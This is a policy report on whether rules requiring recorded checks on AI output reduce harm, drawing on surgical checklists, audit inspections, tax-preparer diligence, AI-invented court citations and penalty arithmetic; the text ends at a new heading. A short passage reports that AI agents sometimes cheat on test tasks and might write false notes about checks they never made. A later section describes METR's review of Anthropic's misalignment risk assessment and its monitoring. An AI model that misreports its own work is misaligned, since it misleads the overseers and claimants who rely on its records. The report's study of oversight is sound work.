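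NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts this as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. A letter can mention AI for other reasons, so the count does not show a pattern of companies using AI to generate their paperwork. Purolea's excuse would not help another company. *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says drug makers remain fully responsible for what AI writes for them and for anything it leaves out.

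Purolea's AI wrote instructions and templates, not records of checks that nobody had made. The contractors who lost their jobs for using AI to grade the answers of OpenAI's models came closer to creating such records, because they submitted a machine's judgement as their own. A claims reviewer would go further by asking a chatbot for a note saying "I compared the draft with the clinic's letter" without having compared them.

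An AI agent might also write a false note without anyone asking it to. Agents sometimes cheat on tasks when researchers test them, which is a good reason to check an agent's description of its own work. An insurer could not use such tests to predict how many of its 10,000 monthly notes would be untrue, because cheating in a test is different from writing a false diligence record.

An agent's statements about its work are in one respect easier to test than a person's. If an agent writes that it compared the draft with the physiotherapy letter, the insurer's log can show whether it retrieved the letter. The insurer could automatically check the agent's notes against the log for every claim, and any note that said the agent had used a document it never opened would be false. This check would not catch an agent that retrieved the letter and misread it, or show whether a person had read anything.

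The note should therefore make clear which parts of the check a person did and which parts software did. The FDA's rule that records be attributable supports this, although the agency wrote it with laboratory staff in mind. If Purolea starts making drugs again, the FDA wants an authorised person in the company's quality unit to review and clear anything an AI agent produces for its compliance work. That is sensible, but an inspector will then have to find out whether the person who cleared a document read it, which Cigna's signatures could not show.

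## Have rules of this kind reduced harm?

It is too early to know whether recording checks on AI output reduces harm. The surveyors' duty is nine months old, and Colorado's act has not taken effect. But hospitals, factories, building firms and armed forces have worked for years under rules that make people record the care they take, and researchers have studied some of the effects. Courts' rules on invented citations are newer, but they are the only ones that concern AI output.

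### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details such as who the patient is and which part of the body the surgeon will operate on. These checks resemble the one on the scan claim, because the team compares a plan with evidence it can see. But the checklist also tells people what to check, so if it saves lives, that may be because the team does the checks, and recording them may add little.

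Haynes and colleagues (2009) tried the checklist in eight hospitals in rich and poor countries. Deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%, and later papers such as *Surgical checklists* usually cite these figures. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied the effect of checklists in Ontario, Canada, after the province made its hospitals publish how often they used one. They compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

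| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations | About 7,700 | About 216,000 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The fall in Ontario's death rate was small enough to be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. Neither study had a control group. The eight hospitals had agreed to take part and their staff knew that researchers were watching, which might explain some of the improvement.

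Ontario's patients were much less likely to die in the first place, so the checklist had fewer deaths to prevent, which explains part of the difference between the studies. The Ontario figures are compatible with a fall in deaths of up to about 20%, though not with one of 47%. A fall of 10% or 15% would be worth having, but even a study of 216,000 operations could miss it.

The other likely reason is that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist. Lucian Leape, an American expert on patient safety, made this argument in an editorial published with the study. Hospitals reported using it almost every time, but three months is not long to change how a surgical team works.

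Later studies from other places support Leape's suspicion about the reports. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records. The records showed 89% of the checklist items as completed, but the video showed that the teams completed only 47%. The teams always held the first two pauses but left out some of the questions, which a record of whether the pause took place would not show.

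Colorado hospitals described the surgical safety checklist as standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that they used it inconsistently. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) sent trained observers into ten hospitals and concluded from 854 observations that compliance was suboptimal. Compliance rates also depend on what a hospital counts as compliance. In *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, 93% of patients' files contained the form, but only 22% of the forms had every item ticked.

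Finishing the checklist seems to matter. The same paper cites research by van Klei and colleagues, in which the odds of death were 56% lower when staff had completed the checklist but no lower when they had completed only part of it. This doesn't show that the checklist caused the whole difference. A team trying to save a patient who is bleeding badly has less time for a form, so some checklists may be incomplete because the patient was dying.

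Randomisation deals with this problem. Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals began using the checklist, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Elsewhere the results are mixed, according to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2016 review of 25 studies. One of those studies, of 6,935 operations in the United States, found that wound infections after bowel surgery had halved, but infections overall and deaths had barely changed. The bowel surgery result may be luck, because researchers who test many kinds of operation separately will sometimes find an improvement by chance.

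The checklist probably does reduce harm when teams carry it out. A legislature that required every deployer to record its checks would be in a similar position to Ontario, because most of the organisations would not have volunteered and would report their own compliance. The Ontario result is therefore a better guide to the effect of such a law than the eight-hospital study, at least for the first few months.

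### Plans to prevent pollution

During the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how they would use or release fewer toxic chemicals. A factory typically had to study its production process, look for ways to cut pollution and set its own goals, but the state did not tell it which changes to make. In Massachusetts, for example, a factory had to write the plan but did not have to carry it out, so a sceptic would expect the rule to produce plans without reducing pollution.

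Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in these states with those in states that had no such law, before and after the laws took effect. The data covered about 31,000 plants, and those required to plan reduced their toxic releases by nearly 30% more than the others. Pollution was falling across the country anyway, and the other states show roughly how far it would have fallen without the laws, so this is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison.

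The comparison still has weaknesses. States that pass such laws may also inspect factories more often or have voters who care more about pollution. The factories measured and reported their own releases, so managers who had just promised the state a reduction had a reason to report one.

The effect did not last, either. About six years after a state adopted its law, Bennear could no longer detect a difference. Perhaps the first plan uncovered the cheap improvements, such as fixing a leaking valve, and later plans mostly repeated the first. If so, a legislature could require one thorough plan and then stop. Factories in other states may also have found the same improvements by then, which would mean the law only brought forward changes that were coming anyway.

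A pollution plan is more like the surveyors' risk register than a note about one lease, because the firm has to study a whole process and can then fix a fault that affects everything it produces. The insurer's equivalent would be a yearly study of where its software goes wrong, which might reveal the overlooked physiotherapy letters without anyone recording 120,000 individual checks.

But a factory that wastes less solvent buys less of it, so its plan can pay for itself. The insurer has to pay for a scan each time it corrects a wrongful denial, so it might write an equally good plan but act on it more slowly, unless wrongful denials also cost it money.

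### "Take 5" cards on a building site

The "Take 5" is the quick hazard check that Provan and Rae described to Australian safety inspectors. Before a task, a worker ticks boxes on a card, writes down the hazards and what they will do about them, and signs it. Many companies use some version of the card, but until recently hardly anyone had tested it.

Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022), in *Should We Cut the Cards?*, studied the use of pre-task risk assessment cards on a large infrastructure project with about 80 workers. They observed normal practice for three months, then had managers enforce the cards, make them optional, ban them, and make them optional again. Workers handed in an average of 101 cards a day when managers enforced the rule and about ten a day when the cards were optional. Managers reported none during the ban.

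A researcher visited throughout and recorded how carefully people worked, including whether they paid attention to others nearby, checked their surroundings and chose suitable tools. None of these measures differed between the phases. The researchers never saw anyone change a plan because of a card, although workers changed plans for other reasons, such as noticing at the site that they needed a different tool.

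The way workers filled in the cards helps to explain this. Most did it in advance, often several cards at once and before they had seen where they would be working. One had completed a whole booklet, and the researcher found future-dated cards in the canteen. A worker jokingly offered to fill one in blind. Sometimes one person wrote the cards for an entire group while the others worked.

The cards were also inaccurate. Workers listed precautions they had not taken and left out others that they had, particularly those that were hard to describe in a few words. These errors made little practical difference, because managers rarely read the cards except to choose a monthly prize winner or investigate an accident.

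Many workers thought the cards were useful for other people but not for themselves. Experienced workers said the cards helped beginners, though they had not learned that way themselves, and people on routine jobs said the cards made sense for dangerous ones. People doing the dangerous jobs did not find them helpful. Havinga and colleagues call this the "Not for Me" effect. It is a reason to be careful with surveys in which professionals approve of a documentation rule in general, such as the RICS consultation.

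One crew filled in cards even during the ban, because the job was risky and new to them and they wanted to "cover their ass". After the crew later had an accident in which heavy pipes fell from a crane, site managers told them to fill in another card for the same reason.

The trial took place on only one site, and the researcher who recorded people's behaviour knew which phase was under way. A site that size has too few accidents to show a change in injuries, so the trial measured careful behaviour instead. In *How does research evidence change the advice you give?*, a discussion on a New Zealand safety forum, one practitioner replied that the sample was narrow and that the cards might work if companies introduced them better. That is possible, but the researchers had already tried to introduce them well. They helped run a meeting where the workers discussed the cards' purpose and agreed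 how many to complete, and the workers still filled them in ahead of time.

The researcher would probably have noticed if going from no cards to 101 a day had made a large difference to how people worked, but could have missed a small one.

How far the trial applies to AI output depends on the form used to record the check. The card had the same general questions for every job, such as whether the worker had suitable protective equipment, and a worker could answer them from the canteen. A reviewer could likewise tick "medical notes reviewed" without opening the file. But a reviewer who has to enter the number of weeks of physiotherapy must get it from the file, or at least from software that has processed it. The trial is therefore strong evidence against forms with general questions, but much weaker evidence about forms that require specific details from the file.

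### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and touched a very hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

The Nimrod had a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence that it was acceptably safe to fly. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence produced it between 2001 and 2005, partly to find dangers of this kind. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people who wrote it assumed the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards it had identified "open" and about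 30% "unclassified", but presented the task as finished. An independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, supported the result without checking it properly.

Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best chance to prevent the accident. If nobody had commissioned it, engineers might still have overlooked the hot pipe, so the document did not cause the fire. But it may have reassured people who would otherwise have kept looking. One accident cannot show how often that happens, and nobody knows how many accidents other safety cases have prevented.

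Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that few people had carefully evaluated whether safety cases work. Her explanation for their failures was that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and she suggested asking them to show how it could be dangerous instead. The auditors who became more confident in a company's controls after writing a detailed memo seem to have had a similar problem.

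Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who developed methods for writing safety cases, had already warned in 2008 that some were written to excuse a finished design and that some went unread after approval. Kelly blamed the way safety cases were done in practice. He still thought the idea sound, because a company that has to set out its argument exposes it to criticism. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended making them shorter and easier to understand, having people who knew the aircraft write them, and renaming them "risk cases".

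The defenders are right that the Nimrod documents contained useful warnings. Anyone who counted the open hazards would have known that the work was unfinished. But if a method works only when people use it conscientiously, it gives the least protection when people are careless, which is when it is most needed.

Leveson's suggestion would be easy to adopt for AI output. The insurer could change its form so that reviewers record the strongest evidence in the file against the AI's draft, instead of whether the draft is correct. For the scan claim, that evidence is the physiotherapy letter.

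### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, though in a few cases nobody confirmed the use of AI.

The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 8 May 2026 there were 1,398, and by late November there were 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Because the total can only go up, the number of cases in each quarter is more informative, and that number fell during 2026.

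| Quarter of 2026 | Cases | Cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| First | 462 | 5.1 |
| Second | 435 | 4.8 |
| Third | 376 | 4.1 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

This fall is probably real, but smaller than it looks because decisions can take months to reach the database. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years. The database held only about 712 at the end of December, so roughly 230 of those, a quarter, were added later. Late additions on that scale could close the gap between the first and third quarters, but they would have to be much larger to explain the low count in the fourth.

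Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and, according to Henderson, also credits greater awareness of the problem. The evidence on models is mixed. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. The error rate fell at first but then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At that rate, a brief with 30 citations would contain about two false ones.

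OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, and newer models seem to do much better. In a Stanford study of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, the newest almost never invented references, according to the Russian magazine TechInsider. If free users received the improved models during 2026, the timing would fit the decline. Court decisions also come weeks or months after the filings they discuss, so an improvement in the spring might not appear in decisions until the autumn.

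There is little reason so far to think the courts' rules have reduced harm. The 10th Circuit's rule has not taken effect, and New York's policy dates only from June. Some judges issued their own certification orders much earlier, but the number of cases kept rising. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries that involved lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 by 12 October.

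That rise does not prove that the orders failed. Far more lawyers were using AI by 2026, and judges and opponents had learned to look for invented cases. Without knowing how many filings used AI, nobody can tell whether the share of those filings with false citations went up or down. The orders may have prevented many mistakes, and the count might have risen even faster without them.

Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted, 885 involved people representing themselves. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's collection reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October, and Lee attributes 64 of them to people representing themselves. Lee (2026) writes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that the technology had not solved the problem as quickly as expected. Many people without a lawyer may never have heard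 of a rule on AI, and some cannot afford the databases needed to check a citation.

Researchers could use this difference to test the rules. A duty that applied only to lawyers should reduce false citations by lawyers more than those by people representing themselves, and only in the courts that adopted it, whereas better models should reduce false citations by both groups in all courts. The 10th Circuit's rule covers both groups, but researchers could still compare its courts with those of neighbouring circuits during 2027, as long as they searched for false citations equally hard in each.

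They would also need to look for errors other than invented cases. Liu and colleagues list four more kinds, including real decisions cited for points they do not support. In their test, an AI agent built on GPT-5 found every invented case but only 84% of the misrepresented decisions. If lawyers start running such a tool before filing, a count of invented cases could fall sharply while judges continue to read arguments that the cited decisions do not support.

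The table shows how strong the evidence is on whether each practice or rule reduced harm. The court rules most closely resemble a duty on deployers, but the evidence on them is the weakest.

| Case | What happened | Strength of the evidence | Likeness to checking AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical checklists | Large falls in deaths and complications in eight hospitals; no clear change across Ontario; fewer complications in a randomised Norwegian trial | Fairly strong that using the checklist helps, weak that requiring hospitals to report its use does | Fairly close, though the checklist also tells staff what to check |
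| Pollution-prevention plans | Toxic releases fell by nearly 30% more than in other states, but the difference faded after about six years | Moderate, with a good comparison group but self-reported releases | Closer to assessing a system than to checking one output |
| "Take 5" cards | No change in how carefully people worked | Moderate that there was no large benefit, on one site and without counting injuries | Close for forms with general tick boxes, less so for specific questions |
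| Nimrod safety case | Missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft | Strong on what went wrong, but one case cannot show whether safety cases work overall | Closer to an impact assessment |
| Court rules on AI citations | Recorded cases rose until early 2026 and then fell | Very weak, because models and awareness changed at the same time and some rules have not started | Very close, but most of the rules ask only for a signature |

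## Who reads the records, and what follows?

A reviewer who expects nobody to read a diligence record has little reason, apart from conscience, to write it truthfully. Auditors, tax preparers, banks and employers already produce similar records, for very different readers.

| Record | Main outside reader | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Audit file | Inspectors who visit every year or every three years | Published criticism of the firm by name, and discipline |
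| Tax preparer's checklist | The tax agency, which receives all of them | Letters, visits and a penalty for each return |
| Bank's report of a suspicious transaction | Financial-crime authorities | An investigation of the customer, or a fine for a bank that stayed silent |
| Bias audit of hiring software in New York City | Anyone who finds it on the employer's website | A daily fine, usually only after a complaint |
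| AI developer's risk report | An outside research group, by agreement with the developer | Published criticism |

### Inspectors who open audit files

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, destroyed many documents about it. In response, Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 to inspect auditors and told it to write a standard on what they must keep. The standard requires that an experienced outsider be able to follow the file, a test the PCAOB adapted from the documentation standard for government audits. Under the text published in the Federal Register (2004), a file must also "clearly demonstrate that the work was in fact performed". The version that takes effect on 15 December 2026 keeps that requirement.

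Congress therefore created inspectors to read the records when it required auditors to keep them. The inspectors make visits every year to firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and once every three years to smaller firms. They choose some of each firm's audits, examine the files, and publish how many had serious deficiencies, meaning they believe the auditors had too little evidence for their opinion. They found six such audits among the 64 they reviewed at PricewaterhouseCoopers in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

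The table gives the combined rate for the Big Four, the largest audit firms. The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and the last comes from Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|
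| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The next two firms did much worse in 2025, with rates of 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. More than 20 years after the documentation standard, inspectors still thought that about a third of the audits they chose at these firms lacked enough support. The duty has arguably not made auditors careful, but the files made it much easier for inspectors to find the weak audits. The rates don't show whether the duty improved auditing, because they include no auditors who worked without it.

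It is also hard to say why the Big Four's rate fell so far in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. The other possible explanations are better audits, a different method of inspection or a more lenient regulator. The PCAOB had a mostly new board and inspection programme by the time it published the results, and Canadian Accountant reports cuts of 9% to its budget and about 5% to its staff. But the improvement began in 2024, when the PCAOB credited its own "focused efforts". Inspectors also reported failures in a third of BDO's audits, so they were still looking for problems.

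*PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, adds that inspectors concentrate on selected audits and risky areas, so the results may not represent a firm's other work or be comparable between years. A deficient audit also does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong.

An insurance regulator would face the same problem. If inspectors found false diligence records in 26% of files one year and 8% the next, nobody could tell whether the reviewers had improved or the inspectors had become less strict. The regulator could find out by keeping 100 old files and having each year's inspectors grade them again alongside the new ones. It would also need to choose files at random to estimate how common false records were.

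Many audits can remain faulty when inspection is weaker. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that PCAOB staff found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they inspected in 2025, and in more than 75% the year before. The PCAOB still has no permanent inspection programme for these auditors, though its chair wants one by early 2027. The different rates may also reflect different kinds of audit.

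### The tax preparer's checklist

Paid tax preparers in the United States must fill in Form 8867, a due-diligence checklist, when a client claims the earned income credit, the child credits, an education credit or head-of-household status. These claims often depend on family circumstances, such as whether a child lived with the client. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can impose a penalty of $650 for each failure to comply, up to $2,600 a return.

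Preparers used to keep the form or an equivalent record in their own files, according to the Journal of Accountancy, but now they submit it with the return. A computer can easily detect a missing form, but a false one is harder to find because a preparer can tick a box about the child's home without asking the client anything.

IRS examiners who visited preparers' offices seem to have found mostly the second problem. The IRS's *Key Facts about EITC Due Diligence Visits*, written when the penalty was only $100 a return, states that more than 90% of proposed penalties were for breaking the "knowledge" requirement, which requires preparers to question information that looks wrong or incomplete. Few were for breaking the separate requirements to complete the form, calculate the credit and keep records.

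A preparer can escape a penalty by showing that their office had sensible procedures, that they routinely followed them, and that the failure was isolated and inadvertent. The firm that employs them cannot use this defence. An insurer's reviewer might deserve similar protection after forgetting one note in 1,700, but a reviewer who never wrote honest notes would not qualify.

The IRS has also tested what happens when a regulator tells careless professionals that it has noticed them. Masken's *IRS Preparer-Level Treatment Tests* describes randomised trials on tax preparers. A statistical model built from random audits had flagged most of their returns for self-employed clients as likely to contain errors. Before the 2013 and 2014 tax seasons, the IRS sent agents to visit some preparers and letters to others, and compared them with similar preparers it did not contact.

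The letter told preparers that many of their returns had features that typically indicate errors. It reminded them to ask clients enough questions and warned them about penalties. The IRS counted preparers as improved if the share of their returns that the model flagged fell by at least five percentage points.

| | Visit from an agent | Letter about due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Improved preparers, compared with the control group, first year | 12 points more | 7 points more |
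| The same, second year | 13 points more | 9 points more |
| Cost for each preparer | Over $100 | Under $1 |
| Cost for each extra preparer who improved, first year | Over $800 | Under $15 |

The last row is calculated from the others. If 100 visits at $100 each lead 12 more preparers to improve, each improvement costs about $830. The IRS dropped the visits because of their cost. The letter may have had a better result in the second year only because the IRS sent it just to preparers with professional credentials that year. Most preparers who improved in the first year stayed improved, at about the same rate as those in the control groups who had improved on their own.

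These results are encouraging, though the IRS measured suspicious returns rather than proven errors. In another test, it sent letters explaining new filing rules for a child tax credit, and claims for the credit fell by about four percentage points relative to the control group. Masken treats this as better compliance, but some of the missing claims may have been valid. An insurance regulator could make the same mistake in reverse if it wrote to insurers about wrongful denials and counted any increase in approvals as an improvement.

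None of these trials tested Form 8867. The IRS found the preparers by reading the returns they had produced, not their records of how they had checked them. A regulator that collected data on claims could do something similar. If one insurer refused scans because patients had not had physiotherapy twice as often as others with similar patients, the regulator could send it a letter and ask for 50 files. The diligence records would then help explain a problem that the regulator had already found in the decisions.

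According to its manual, the IRS now scores preparers on factors such as how many returns they prepare, how serious the problems are and whether they improved after earlier contact. It then chooses among letters, calls, visits and audits of clients. Taxpayer Advocate Service (2020), an independent office within the IRS, cites another test in which investigators pose as clients. In a small 2014 study of this kind, the preparers made significant errors. An insurance regulator could likewise submit invented claims with a physiotherapy letter near the end of the file.

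### Why banks report too much

Regulators can also receive more records than they can use. Governments fine banks that fail to report transactions that might involve money laundering. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how a higher fine can leave the authorities knowing less. When a bank reports only its strongest suspicions, investigators know where to look. If the fine is high enough, the bank protects itself by reporting weak suspicions too, and investigators can no longer use its reports to tell one customer from another.

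Suppose, for example, that a bank's software flags 1,000 transactions. For 100 of them, the chance of money laundering is 30%, and for the other 900 it is 1%. Each report costs the bank $100 to write. Assume that the government eventually discovers all the laundering and fines the bank for any it did not report.

With a fine of $5,000, not reporting a weak case costs the bank $50 on average, which is less than a report costs, so the bank reports only the 100 strong cases. With a fine of $20,000, the average rises to $200, and the bank reports all 1,000 cases. If investigators have time for 100 reports, they find about 30 cases of laundering under the lower fine but only about four under the higher one, unless the bank also tells them which cases it found most suspicious. Takáts's remedies include lower fines and a fee for each report, which would make banks more selective about what they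 report.

A later Italian study, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), found a better outcome. It compared the change in banks' reporting after the authorities inspected them with the change at other banks. Inspections increased reporting, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the extra reports were not just low-quality ones. Perhaps inspectors who examine a bank's methods can push it to find more real cases, whereas a bank that only fears a fine for failing to report has no reason to be selective.

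With AI output, excessive reporting would probably take the form of reviewers putting too much in each record. If regulators punished insurers whenever a reviewer failed to record a doubt that later proved important, reviewers would soon list a dozen standard doubts on every claim: the scan might be illegible, the diagnosis code might be out of date, the AI might have missed a letter. The manager trying to count overlooked physiotherapy letters would find the possibility mentioned 10,000 times a month. A penalty for false statements would not have this effect, because an honest reviewer could avoid the penalty with a short note.

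### A hiring law that few employers seemed to follow

New York City has tried making the public the main reader. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly independent audit of each tool for race and gender bias. They must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these documents in October and November 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. Across 391 employers they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time were hardly better, with 14 reports and 12 notices.

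Wright and colleagues could not say how many of the others had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on the tool's score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and they do not have to publish that decision. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This situation is called "null compliance": an outsider finds no published record and cannot tell whether the law required one.

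Publication may also have discouraged honest employers. The law sets no limit on bias, but an employer that publishes a bad result gives lawyers evidence for a discrimination case. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. In the published reports, only nine of the 386 ratios comparing how often the tools favoured different groups fell below 0.8, a common warning level for discrimination. Yet auditors in the companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. If they were right, the reports that employers published were mainly the good ones.

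The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies largely on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published their study. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper (2026). A summary of the audit, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had trouble finding breaches, especially when employers had disclosed nothing. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department found one breach among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 possible ones in the same records. The difference therefore lay in how well each read them. The city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises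 Improvements*.

The fine is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, which could be serious for a medium-sized employer. The city checks far fewer than all employers each year, but even if it checked every one and caught one breach in 17, fines at the maximum rate would average about $32,000 a year per employer in breach.

A duty to record checks on AI output would fail if deployers could quietly decide that it did not apply to them. The rules for surveyors already have this gap, because surveyors need not record a decision that their use of AI is immaterial. A legislature could close it by requiring a short, dated explanation from any deployer that uses AI in a listed type of decision but thinks itself exempt. Inspectors would then at least have a list of these companies, with reasons they could test.

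### An outside reader at Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic lets outsiders read some of its records about its own models. This example concerns a developer rather than a deployer, and the records are more like impact assessments than a reviewer's notes because they assess whole systems. It still illustrates how much depends on what the reader gets to see.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, includes a long argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models not being capable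 enough to do such harm, rather than to the company's safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report, which led them to think that its monitoring of its models was worse than the public evidence suggested. An insurer's regulator could miss a similar weakness if it saw only a summary of the diligence records, such as a completion rate.

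METR read more for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic supplied extensive private data as well as the internal report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

METR cannot fine Anthropic or order it to change anything. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or removed any passage, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any power METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre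 with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

The reviews show that METR was willing to publish criticism despite these ties, but not what it would have done if the company had objected strongly. A regulator that needed insurers' permission to read their records would have the same weakness, and the insurers with the worst records would have the most reason to refuse.

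Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the misalignment assessment and included the result in the report. An insurer could similarly have software read all 120,000 of its yearly diligence records and send the unusual ones to a person. This would find copied notes cheaply, provided the same model had not written them.

### How large the penalty would have to be

The invented insurer spends $50,000 a month on checking. Suppose it could stop, have software write false records at almost no cost, and keep the money. If it cared only about profit, it would do so unless

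*chance of inspection × chance that the inspector detects the false records × penalty > money saved.*

If the regulator inspects 1% of insurers each month and detects the falsehood half the time, the chance of getting caught is 0.5%. The penalty would have to exceed $50,000 divided by 0.005, or $10 million. Better inspection quickly reduces the penalty needed.

| Chance of inspection | Chance of detection | Penalty needed |
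|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | $10 million |
| 10% | 50% | $1 million |
| 10% | 90% | About $560,000 |
| 100% | 50% | $100,000 |

These figures assume that each inspection covers one month. If the insurer faced only a 1% chance of inspection in a whole year, it would save $600,000, and the penalty would have to exceed $120 million.

Colorado's new AI act mostly exempts health insurers, but its maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation is a useful comparison. If a month of false records counted as one violation, the expected penalty would be 0.5% of $20,000, or $100, and no insurer would spend $50,000 to avoid that.

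The result reverses if each decision counts separately, as each affected person does in Colorado. Ten thousand false records could then cost $200 million, and the expected penalty would be $1 million, 20 times the saving. For a single claim, the insurer saves $5 by skipping the check and risks an average of $100. The IRS penalty works the same way. If a preparer saves $8 by not spending ten minutes questioning a client, a $650 penalty outweighs the saving when the chance of getting caught is above roughly 1.2%.

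A judge would probably hesitate to order $200 million for records that had harmed nobody the state could identify, and $20,000 per record is only the maximum. The state might also have to prove each violation. Suppose an inspector reads 200 false records and can prove that 100 of them are false. At $20,000 each, the penalty is $2 million. With a 1% chance of inspection, the insurer expects to lose only $20,000 a month, which is less than it saves. For the expected penalty to exceed the savings, the inspector would have to prove that more than 250 records are false, which means reading more than 500 at the same rate.

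A period for fixing breaches can undo all of this. If the insurer has 60 days to fix a breach after an inspector finds it, it can skip its checks until it is caught, then start checking and never pay the penalty, whatever its size. Colorado's exception for knowing or repeated breaches helps, since a manager who tells staff to invent records does so knowingly. But the state has to prove that the breach was knowing. If it could prove this in only one case in four, the penalty for a month of false records would have to rise from $10 million to $40 million.

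The calculation underestimates how readily people who are careless but not dishonest will improve. The IRS letters improved some preparers' work even though, according to Masken, the Justice Department handled fewer than 50 cases a year and there were about 700,000 registered preparers, so those people were not responding to a high chance of prosecution. They may not have known the rules, or may have been embarrassed that someone had noticed. A claims reviewer also has more to lose than the calculation implies, because the insurer keeps the $50,000 and the reviewer may lose a job or a licence.

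A manager who sets an impossible workload fits the formula better, since the savings appear in that manager's budget. A regulator would deter that manager more by spending money on reading the records than by asking for a higher maximum penalty. Rechecking 500 claims from one company at six minutes each takes 50 hours. Colorado's legislature budgeted for 0.4 of a full-time employee, who could do that in about three weeks.

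## How much checking is enough, and how a record could prove it

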